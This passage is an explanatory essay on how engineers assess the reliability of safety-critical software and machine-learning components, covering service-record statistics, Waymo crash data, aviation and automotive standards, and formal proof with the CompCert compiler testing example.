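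A company and its partner wanted to put their software into new American nuclear power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls that his task, in work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was to find grounds for accepting or rejecting this claim. By the formula in the previous section, 50 years without a failure at one plant give only even odds of another 50. Even those odds assume that the software has not changed, that it will be used in a similar way, and that someone would have noticed a failure.

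A contributor to the same mailing list, in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, asked why hours should count at all. If a program has a fatal flaw that its surroundings never trigger, it will run without failure for a thousand years, so why not call it proven after one hour? Hours count because surroundings vary, and a leap day or a rare combination of alarms can take a long time to occur. More hours therefore reveal more about that environment, but nothing about conditions that never occur in it. This is how guidance software with a good record on the Ariane 4 rocket could fail on the first Ariane 5.

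### How much reliability a usage record supports

Bishop and colleagues use a formula that puts several of these conditions into numbers. It comes from a theory that Bishop and Bloomfield published in 1996, and it sets a lower limit on the mean time to failure (MTTF):

MTTF ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

Here t is the total usage time of all copies, N is the number of faults at release, d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before the developers fix it, and e is the constant 2.718.

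The limit follows from the most that a single fault can add to the program's failure rate. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and the developers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that it is still there after a usage time t is e^(−λt), so on average it adds λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. The developers have almost certainly removed a frequent fault by then, and a very rare fault adds little, so the worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/t, where the fault adds 1/(e × t). N faults can therefore add at most N/(e × t), and inverting this gives the limit for d = 1. If only one failure in d leads to a repair, faults survive d times as long, and the limit falls by a factor of d.

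Suppose that 2,000 copies of a program have each run for five years, which makes 10,000 years of use. It had 100 faults at release, and the developers needed two failures to fix each one:

MTTF ≥ (2.718 × 10,000) / (100 × 2) ≈ 136 years

If they had needed ten failures per fault, the limit would be 27 years.

Now the supplier adds new functions, which bring 20 new faults. A month later, the 2,000 copies have run the new version for about 167 years in total. The new faults alone hold the limit to:

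(2.718 × 167) / (20 × 2) ≈ 11 years

With the remaining old faults included, the limit is about 10 years. The supplier has changed only part of the program, but the reliability that its record can support has fallen by more than nine-tenths. It would take nearly three years at the same level of use to get back to 136 years. If the supplier made a similar upgrade every year, the limit would never recover to that level. Just before the next upgrade, it would be 74 years at the end of the first year, 61 at the end of the second and 42 at the end of the tenth. Bishop and colleagues therefore warn that a product with constantly changing functions shows no overall growth in reliability, and may become less reliable.

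These figures limit what an engineer can claim, but the program may perform much better. They also assume that repairs introduce no new faults, and they depend on an estimate of N, usually based on the program's size and the quality of its development. Despite these doubts, Bishop and colleagues' practical advice still holds. They recommend that organisations try new versions in less critical applications first, so that the new functions accumulate usage before much depends on them.

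The formula also shows how hard the aviation target is to meet. Even with a single fault that the developers fix at its first failure, the time between failures that can be claimed is only 2.7 times the usage to date. A claim of a billion hours would need about 370 million hours in service, so the evidence would be available only after the aircraft had carried a great many passengers.

### Downer's explanation of why airliners are so reliable

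John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that the industry reached its present reliability largely through that service. He makes the case at length in his book *Rational Accidents* and more briefly in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

Downer argues that to build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need tests and models that capture whatever might go wrong that often. For a target ten times as strict, they have to capture events ten times as rare. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, an obscure interaction between a material and the weather could matter, and no test or model reproduces the world in such detail. Some failures will therefore come from reasonable beliefs that happened to be wrong. Downer calls these "rational accidents", partly because it is rational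 to expect them.

Yet airliners' critical systems do achieve such figures. Downer attributes this to manufacturers calculating and measuring what they could, then spending decades learning from the failures that remained. They paid for investigations of accidents and near misses, and had to be willing to accept findings of fault. They also kept the jetliner's basic design stable, delaying or giving up new materials and architectures that promised a commercial advantage.

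Experience with older aircraft applies to newer ones because the design stays stable. A lesson about metal fatigue in one aircraft is useful for the next if their structures are similar, but a radically new structure has its own unknown weaknesses and no service history that could have revealed them. In terms of the Bishop–Bloomfield formula, small changes keep the number of new faults low. Downer adds that regulators cannot fully enforce the practice of keeping changes small. They can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but they cannot precisely define the boundary between the two.

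Rushby and colleagues rely much more on assessment before service, which is the source of their prior confidence that software has no relevant fault. Somebody also has to decide whether the first aircraft may carry passengers before it has any service record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini take a middle position. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they consider gradual deployment inevitable because any claim of ultra-high dependability has a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

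Downer calls rigorous analysis vital and denies only that it can establish the last few orders of magnitude of reliability. His main example suggests how much the earlier ones depend on it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. Downer finds this alarming because it was *not* a rational accident, and ordinary checks should have caught it. Engineers also rely on assessment before service when they decide that a change is small enough for the old record to apply. The two accounts seem to disagree mainly about a radically new design that has passed every assessment. Rushby and colleagues' account gives some reason to trust it on its first day in service, and Downer's gives much less.

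### What 271 million driverless miles show

This disagreement matters for self-driving taxis, a new product that depends on learned models. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

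The company compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, because its benchmark rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. It also raises the human injury figures because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

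The counts in this table follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
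| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. A biased comparison could explain part of them, but dropping the correction for unreported injury crashes, for example, would only lower the first reduction to about 74 per cent. The last row is less reliable because a few missing police reports could considerably change its count of three. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as unknown without one.

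The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and in seven that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller, at 48 per cent, for front-to-rear collisions (88 compared with 169), which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most of those, another driver seems to have run into the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for all American operators of driverless cars. Most of the reports were about Waymo. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes reported between August 2025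 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

An automated car that is hit from behind can still be at fault, since it might brake or stop where people don't expect it. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway it was not qualified to use and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it struck a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out a crash like this if nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that weren't hit. This exclusion makes the Waymo and human data comparable, but it leaves out a kind of harm that a cautious automated driver may cause more often than a person does.

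#### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, over some 50 million driverless miles. That rate is 68 per cent below the human rate, and the same Poisson calculation gives an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS itself decided which crashes to count but relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Other American operators don't publish their driverless miles, so nobody can calculate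 their rates.

"Human drivers" here includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo made a stricter comparison, with recent human-driven models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those models and 92 per cent fewer than all cars. The roads differ too. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

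A driverless taxi is also often empty, so a crash may have no occupant to injure. Jang found that 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44 per cent, which closes about 42 per cent of the gap. These shares measure how often a crash causes injury, so they do not directly show how much smaller the reduction in injury crashes per mile would be. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the idea that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

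### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo called these data "unequivocal" in its September 2026 announcement. That description is close to accurate for injuries. For deaths, Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it publishes no separate figure.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive *without a death* to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. But Waymo's record includes at least one death. *Data*, a news report about the Phoenix service, describes how a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo, falling into the road and being hit by another car. Even if this were the only death, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure of 1.09. A fleet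 as deadly as the average American driver would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, and about one time in five it would have no more than one. To show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, Waymo would need to drive a total of about 435 million miles without a second death.

The large drop in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since the two usually have similar causes. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only an automated driver would make, and such a mistake could be rare enough to be missing from the record so far.

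### Does a retrained model keep its predecessor's record?

The 271 million miles were driven by many versions of Waymo's software, unlike a person's record, which belongs to one driver. Waymo combines the versions in most of its analyses because smaller groups would have less statistical power, and it notes that studies of automatic emergency braking combine several manufacturers' products. That comparison supports an estimate of the average effect. But a passenger in a newly updated taxi is more concerned with the new version, and an average would not reassure them about it, just as it would not reassure anyone about a manufacturer's next braking system.

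The combined record is recent, with about a third of the miles in the four older cities dating from the first half of 2026. But it meets the conditions for "proven in use" to varying degrees. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, so its failures are reported better than those of most industrial components. It is harder to show that past use resembles future use as the service expands to Denver and to freeways, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. The record does not meet the condition that the version stay the same at all.

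Insurers have to set a price anyway. In Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, each software release is a discontinuous change in the risk, which the classical actuarial methods cannot represent. Jang's model therefore lets risk differ by city and by version, and blends each group's own record with the combined one. In a simplified form that Jang derives for cities, the weight on the group's own record is:

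Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

where n is the number of crashes in that record and τ measures how much the groups typically differ. The remaining weight, 1 − Z, goes to the combined record. Applied to versions, the formula gives one with 20 crashes a weight of 17 per cent on its own record if versions usually differ by about a tenth (τ = 0.1), and 83 per cent if they differ much more (τ = 0.5).

Until a new version has had a crash, n is zero and the formula uses only its predecessors' record. An insurer can reasonably set prices this way, because claims will soon come in and the prices can be adjusted. A safety argument made this way assumes what it needs to show, that the new version comes from the same family as the old ones. The Bishop–Bloomfield formula leads to the opposite extreme. Retraining can alter a model's response to any input, so a cautious engineer might count every fault as new and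 calculate the limit as if the system had never been used. Evidence that the two versions behave alike can justify a position in between. For instance, developers can replay recorded drives through both and examine every case in which the new one chooses differently. How much of the old record they can then count depends on whether those drives include the situations in which the new version is worse.

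Waymo says it evaluates each candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment, then uses crash data to check whether this process works. It does not rely on miles driven by earlier software to justify a new release. On that view, the service record belongs to the process that approves the software. That process can stay in place however many times the model is retrained, so this is the most convincing way to use earlier models' experience to support a new one.

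To judge the process that approves releases, engineers should count the releases it has approved rather than the miles those releases have covered. If one in 50 of the releases it approved were dangerous, it would still have a 55 per cent chance of approving 30 in a row without a dangerous one (0.98³⁰). The millions of miles behind each release help to show that the release was safe, but they still test only 30 approvals. The process can also change. Downer reads the missing bolts as a sign that Boeing had gradually abandoned the engineering culture behind its reliability, while its historical record was still among the best in the world.

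## Judging a component by how it was made

A development process can count as evidence before a product has any service record. Regulators in aviation and industry accept software largely on the records of how its developers specified, checked and tested it. Thomas explains the origin of this practice in a 2017 lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems*. Safety engineers used to calculate how often parts would fail through wear or corrosion, and they assumed that good practice would eliminate *systematic* failures, which come from the design. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are nearly all systematic, and the argument that it is safe has to depend almost entirely on good practice.

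### How an integrity level becomes a list of tasks

DO-178C, the aviation guidance, bases a program's design assurance level on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many *objectives* the developers must meet. An objective is a result they must demonstrate, such as that the source code complies with the detailed design. Some objectives require *independence*, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

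| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | With independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of a decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

IEC 61508, the industrial standard, instead lists techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each safety integrity level (SIL). For example, it highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission in writing.

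The target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, is 100 times as strict as the target for hazardous failures, about one in 10 million. Yet level A adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks to level B, and nobody has shown that this extra work makes software 100 times more reliable.

### One requirement, from hazard to test

Suppose that a team is writing the software for an airliner's thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The safety analysis finds that a reverser opening in flight could be catastrophic, so the software is level A. A system requirement follows, that the reversers must open only on the ground. The software requirement is more exact: allow opening only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust, and either the wheels are carrying weight or the aircraft is less than ten feet up. A programmer turns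 this into one line of code:

allow = selected AND (weight OR low)

The team records the links between the hazard, both requirements, the line of code and the tests. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that engineers have to demonstrate this *traceability* at every step of the refinement. They can follow the links forwards to find a requirement nobody implemented, or backwards to find code nobody asked for.

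The testers work from the requirement, then measure how much of the code their tests exercised. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here, out of eight possible combinations:

| Test | Reverse selected | Weight on wheels | Below ten feet | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
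| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the height. If the programmer had typed AND instead of OR, tests 1 and 4 would fail. Level B's weaker measure could miss this mistake, because it can be satisfied by one test with every condition true and another with every condition false, and both would still pass.

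But all four tests depend on the requirement being right. If ten feet is too high for a reverser to open safely, the software will pass and the aircraft will still be dangerous. Reviewers with experience of aircraft have to catch that kind of mistake.

### When the supplier has no such records

A nuclear plant that buys a commercial controller often can't get records like these. The manufacturer sells mainly to factories and may have little reason to reconstruct its paperwork for a few nuclear customers. In the United States, engineers can qualify such a product through *commercial-grade dedication*. A 1996 guideline from the Electric Power Research Institute, TR-106439, adapts this process to digital equipment.

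Engineers buying a controller for a safety role begin by listing the characteristics it needs. They can check its dimensions, firmware version and response time on a bench, but not how carefully the supplier designed the software or controls changes to it. To assess that, they visit the supplier, read its design documents and fault reports, and question the developers. They may also run special tests, watch the product being made and consider its record in use. Their conclusion applies only to the version they assessed, so they also need a way to learn about later changes.

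Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation divides the argument into two parts. Under "production excellence", assessors compare the supplier's development work with a standard such as IEC 61508 and compensate for any gaps, for example by adding missing tests. Under "independent confidence building", people who had no part in the development examine the finished product, perhaps by analysing its code or running statistical tests. This independent work matters most when the supplier's records are thin, because it can reveal faults that would not appear in them.

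A single program in a nuclear plant also doesn't have to be as reliable as one in an airliner. Thomas quotes a common position in which international nuclear regulators advise "extreme caution" about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs more protection than that, its engineers can't rely only on the documentation for one controller.

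### Does a good process predict a low failure rate?

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an American expert committee, concluded that better processes can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak for a good process to be evidence of dependability. A factory that makes thousands of identical bolts can test a sample, judge the process from it and trust the rest, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The committee warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

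The committee wanted developers to state exactly what they claim about a product and to support the claim with tests and analysis of that product. Process would still have a role, for instance in showing that the software in the field is the version that was tested. Developers could choose their own methods, though the committee thought the demand for evidence would stretch the best current practice to its limit.

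Few studies have measured the connection directly. One of them, German and Mooney's *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis* (2001), examined software for the C-130J military transport aircraft. The software's developers had followed DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, yet the analysis found safety-critical errors and no significant difference between level A and level B software. This is evidence against relying on the extra steps at level A, but it doesn't show that the work common to both levels is useless. The study counted errors in the code rather than failures, and different errors may cause failures at very different rates.

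Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a developer's track record could show even under favourable assumptions. Suppose that a firm has completed n similar projects with the same process, and all of them succeeded. An observer who began with no idea of the process's chance of success, p, now gives more weight to high values of p. The chance that the next project succeeds is the average of p over this revised belief:

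∫₀¹ p × (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

A firm that has completed ten projects without a failure has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding on the next one, and after 98 the chance is 99 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, the firm would need 998 successes without a failure, which is more safety-critical projects than most firms will ever complete.

The formula gives the length of track record needed to justify the prior confidence that Rushby and colleagues' method requires. To be 95 per cent confident from the track record alone that a new program has no relevant fault, an assessor needs 18 earlier programs from the same process, all free of such faults. If one of the earlier programs had a fault, 38 earlier programs are needed. Nobody can directly observe that the earlier programs were fault-free.

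The formula limits the argument that a firm's next product will be safe because its earlier ones were. It doesn't limit all process evidence in the same way, because an assessor who has also examined the new program doesn't have to start from ignorance. Assessors still weigh that other evidence largely by judgment. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini listed "injecting some rigour" into the use of process evidence among the research needs.

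### Judging the people instead of the machine

Regulators also rely on evidence that doesn't appear in any development record. Downer argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quietly assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft. In his first example, engineers test a running jet engine by firing birds into it. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots because it thinks the fan blades then take the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubted this reasoning, since aircraft often fly faster than that at low altitude. Settling the question requires detailed knowledge of how a particular blade breaks, and the people who know this best usually work for the engine's manufacturer.

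The FAA therefore appoints some of the manufacturers' own engineers to act on its behalf. They typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. According to Downer, the number of these engineers for each member of the FAA's own certification staff rose from about 3 in 1980 to 11 in 1992. On the Boeing 747-400, the FAA branches that dealt with advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans. An internal review found that FAA staff did not know the new flight management system well enough to contribute much to its testing requirements.

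Such engineers can tell a regulator things that aren't in the paperwork. But they work for a company that loses money when certification is delayed. The FAA chooses, trains and supervises them to limit this conflict of interest, and Congress tightened the supervision in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The arrangement also needs people with long experience of the technology, and hardly anyone has worked on neural networks in aircraft for 15 years.

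### Where the chain breaks for a learned model

The thrust reverser team could trace a line of code back to the hazard because a person had written each step. A team that trains a network to recognise stop signs can also start with a hazard and a system requirement, but it then has to specify what a stop sign looks like in every image the camera might produce. Goodloe asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be, even for a developer with many gigabytes of bird pictures.

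Training then produces millions of *weights*, the numbers that determine the network's output. No single weight implements the requirement about stop signs, so engineers have nothing to trace the requirement to. A colleague also cannot review the weights line by line, as one could with the reverser code.

Code coverage also means little for a neural network, because the program that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights. One photograph of an empty road may execute nearly every line. Researchers have proposed measuring how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but Goodloe thinks such coverage is easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

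Conventional methods still work for the program that runs the network and for the hardware it runs on. They can also work for the network itself if it replaces something that engineers already know how to specify. Goodloe's example is a fuel management system in which a learned model might need much less computing power than the conventional version. Testers can write down what the system should do and check the model against it. Goodloe therefore recommends concentrating on such applications and treating perception as a problem for basic research. Car makers have gone ahead with learned perception without waiting for that research, so other researchers have tried to design a process for it.

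### AMLAS, a process for learned components

Researchers at the University of York developed one of the most detailed methods, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages with the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise road signs. The developers build a safety case by filling in a template argument at each stage. The numbers below are illustrative.

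The developers begin by defining the component's role in the car, because the importance of an error depends on its effects. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it applies an exit road's sign to the motorway, the car may brake hard in fast traffic. Other parts of the car, such as a map that records stop signs, may reduce the harm from either mistake.

Next, the developers translate the car's safety requirements into requirements on the model. A car at 30 miles per hour that reacts in half a second and brakes comfortably needs about 37 metres to stop, so they might require recognition at 40 metres. At that distance, a sign 75 centimetres wide fills only about 31 pixels of a high-definition image with a 60-degree view. The model must recognise signs that small, even in rain or low sun or when a branch hides part of the sign. Under AMLAS, the developers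 must argue that these requirements on the model are equivalent to the original safety requirements.

The third stage covers the data, which partly serve as a specification. AMLAS requires developers to check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A set containing only photographs of large, clean signs in sunshine would fail, however many it included. If the developers distinguish four kinds of weather, three of light, four degrees of concealment and five distances, they have 240 combinations to cover. They also have to check the labels, because a model can learn to repeat a labeller's mistakes.

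During training, the developers record which designs and settings they tried and why they chose the final model. These records matter partly because a team may train many versions and keep the one with the best test score. Some of that score may be due to luck, and luck is likely to account for more of it when the team has tried more versions.

Verification, the fifth stage, therefore uses data that the developers have not seen. As calculated in the section on testing, 4,602 independent signs without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 1,000, with 99 per cent confidence. Showing this separately for each of the 240 combinations would take about 1.1 million signs, so a team has to pool data from different combinations and argue that the model behaves similarly across them. If the model fails in some condition, such as rain at dusk, the team may have to revise the requirements and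 collect more data.

In the last stage, the team installs the model in the car and checks whether the car still meets its safety requirements. The team also plans how to detect and record errors once the car is in use. The car's cameras may differ from those that took the training pictures, or a city may introduce a new kind of sign. The team needs to notice such changes before they cause a crash, and it has to repeat the affected stages when it retrains the model.

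AMLAS makes the developers' assumptions visible, so an independent reviewer can challenge them. But a model can learn the wrong thing from good data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that identified bears by the snow in the background. This can happen even when every label in the data set is correct. The report adds that data are always an incomplete specification, so safety depends on the model responding sensibly to inputs that fall between its training examples. In conventional software, the requirements and the code give engineers reasons to expect this, but with AMLAS much more depends on the verification tests.

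The method is also too new to have a useful track record. Few, if any, products have completed a full service life under AMLAS, so an assessor applying the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula to them would have to start with n close to zero. Paterson and colleagues also designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, not for large language models.

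### Rules for cars and aircraft

Car makers have had guidance of this kind since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800. It covers safety requirements, data, verification and monitoring after release, and like AMLAS it requires an assurance argument. It supplements two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal error rate, so the developer must justify one for each use. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less international agreement than a full standard.

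The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. It covers most of what AMLAS does but ties it to aviation's certification rules, and EASA (2026) says the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. EASA also distinguishes the trained model from the one that runs on the aircraft. Engineers often simplify a network to fit the onboard computer, for example by rounding its weights. This can change the network's outputs, so they have to verify the model again after the conversion.

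In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still described the first as a proposal, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for those areas. In June, EASA (2026) released a separate concept paper for comment that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

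Industry is writing a more detailed standard through two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE. They set up a joint committee in 2019, and its draft has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European group's web page, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

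The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and in aircraft it applies only up to level C. A developer couldn't use it for a learned model whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic, such as one that moved the A320's elevators with nothing to limit its commands. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue.

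The FAA works more case by case, determining what evidence is necessary from the applications manufacturers submit. Its *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine learning research, says that assurance of machine learning systems cannot rely on traditional aviation methods. The agency published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but appears to have issued no rule specifically for learned models by October 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American research report from June 2026, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

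## What mathematical proof covers

A *formal proof* can cover all the inputs a component will receive, most of which a team can't test. Engineers write down a property the program must have, describe the program mathematically, and show by logic that no possible run of it breaks the property. They usually have software check the steps, because such proofs are too long for people to check reliably.

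The thrust reverser code in the previous section is simple enough to prove by hand:

allow = selected AND (weight OR low)

Suppose we want to prove that the reversers never open unless the wheels are carrying weight or the aircraft is less than ten feet up. An AND is true only if both sides are true, so "allow" can be true only if the bracket is true, and the bracket is true only if at least one of those two conditions holds. This proof covers all eight combinations, while the four tests in that section covered half of them, and it would still hold if "selected" stood for a calculation with billions of possible inputs.

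### The program on paper and the program in the machine

Engineers can prove the wrong property. Like the four tests, this proof would not show that ten feet is too high. Littlewood and Strigini grant that formal methods help engineers see what their top-level requirements imply, but a proof still assumes that the written specification matches what the engineers intended.

The mathematical description may also differ from the machine. In ordinary arithmetic, x + 1 is always greater than x. On a computer that stores signed whole numbers in 32 bits, the largest number is 2,147,483,647, and adding one to it can produce the most negative number. A proof that assumes ordinary arithmetic can therefore contain no mistakes, and the program could still do something the proof ruled out.

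In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that yet qualified. Engineers have since verified some substantial programs, including the operating system kernel seL4 and flight control software at Airbus. In both cases they verified the source code, so a faulty compiler could still introduce errors into the program that runs.

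### Testing a compiler that came with a proof

Researchers at the University of Utah spent three years looking for faults in C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes their tool, Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

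This works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves the result of 191 kinds of operation undefined and allows a choice for 52 more, so most of the work in building Csmith went into avoiding them.

The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, among them 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC mistranslated a comparison of 1 with 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as the larger number. Programmers often switch off a compiler's optimisations to avoid such errors, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even then.

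One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that silently produced wrong code in CompCert's front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. It omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction, so CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory with a field that stops at 32,768. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

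Csmith found none of the bugs in CompCert's proved middle part, where compilers rearrange code to make it faster, that it had found in every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had not found any case where the newest version produced wrong code. Csmith didn't generate floating-point arithmetic, text strings or recursion, so these tests are little evidence about those features. But it had needed only a few hours to find wrong code from each of the commercial compilers, so the comparison is good evidence that the proof eliminated a whole class of faults. The faults Csmith did find in CompCert were in the code outside the proof and in the description of the hardware.

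An assessor can use this to decide where to look for doubt. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that each assumption behind an argument holds and, to be cautious, treating the system as failed whenever one does not. Suppose an assessor estimates a 2 per cent chance that the property is wrong, a 2 per cent chance that the model doesn't match the machine, and a 1 per cent chance that the proof-checking software made a mistake. The chance of at least one of these errors is at most 5 per cent, whether or not they are independent. That leaves at least 95 per cent confidence that the program has no relevant fault, which is the starting confidence in the section on testing. None of the 5 per cent doubt comes from the proof itself, so a longer or more elaborate proof wouldn't reduce it.

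### Promises between separate owners

Proof becomes much harder when systems are combined. Two systems, each with 1,000 possible states, have up to a million joint states, and ten such systems have up to 10³⁰. In *Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)* (2016), Aiello, Rodes and colleagues consider the interactions in a system of systems essentially untestable, and note that the same rapid growth in states often hinders proofs about whole systems.

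They recommend reasoning from *assume–guarantee contracts* instead. Each owner guarantees a property of its own system, assuming the neighbouring systems keep certain properties. Engineers prove each guarantee separately and then check that every assumption matches another owner's guarantee.

In an invented example, one company runs a level crossing and another runs the trains. A sensor 1,000 metres before the road detects each train, and the barriers take 30 seconds to come down.

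| System | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | A train takes at least 40 seconds from the sensor to the road | The crossing transmits a speed limit of 25 metres per second to each train, and the barriers are down 10 seconds before it arrives |
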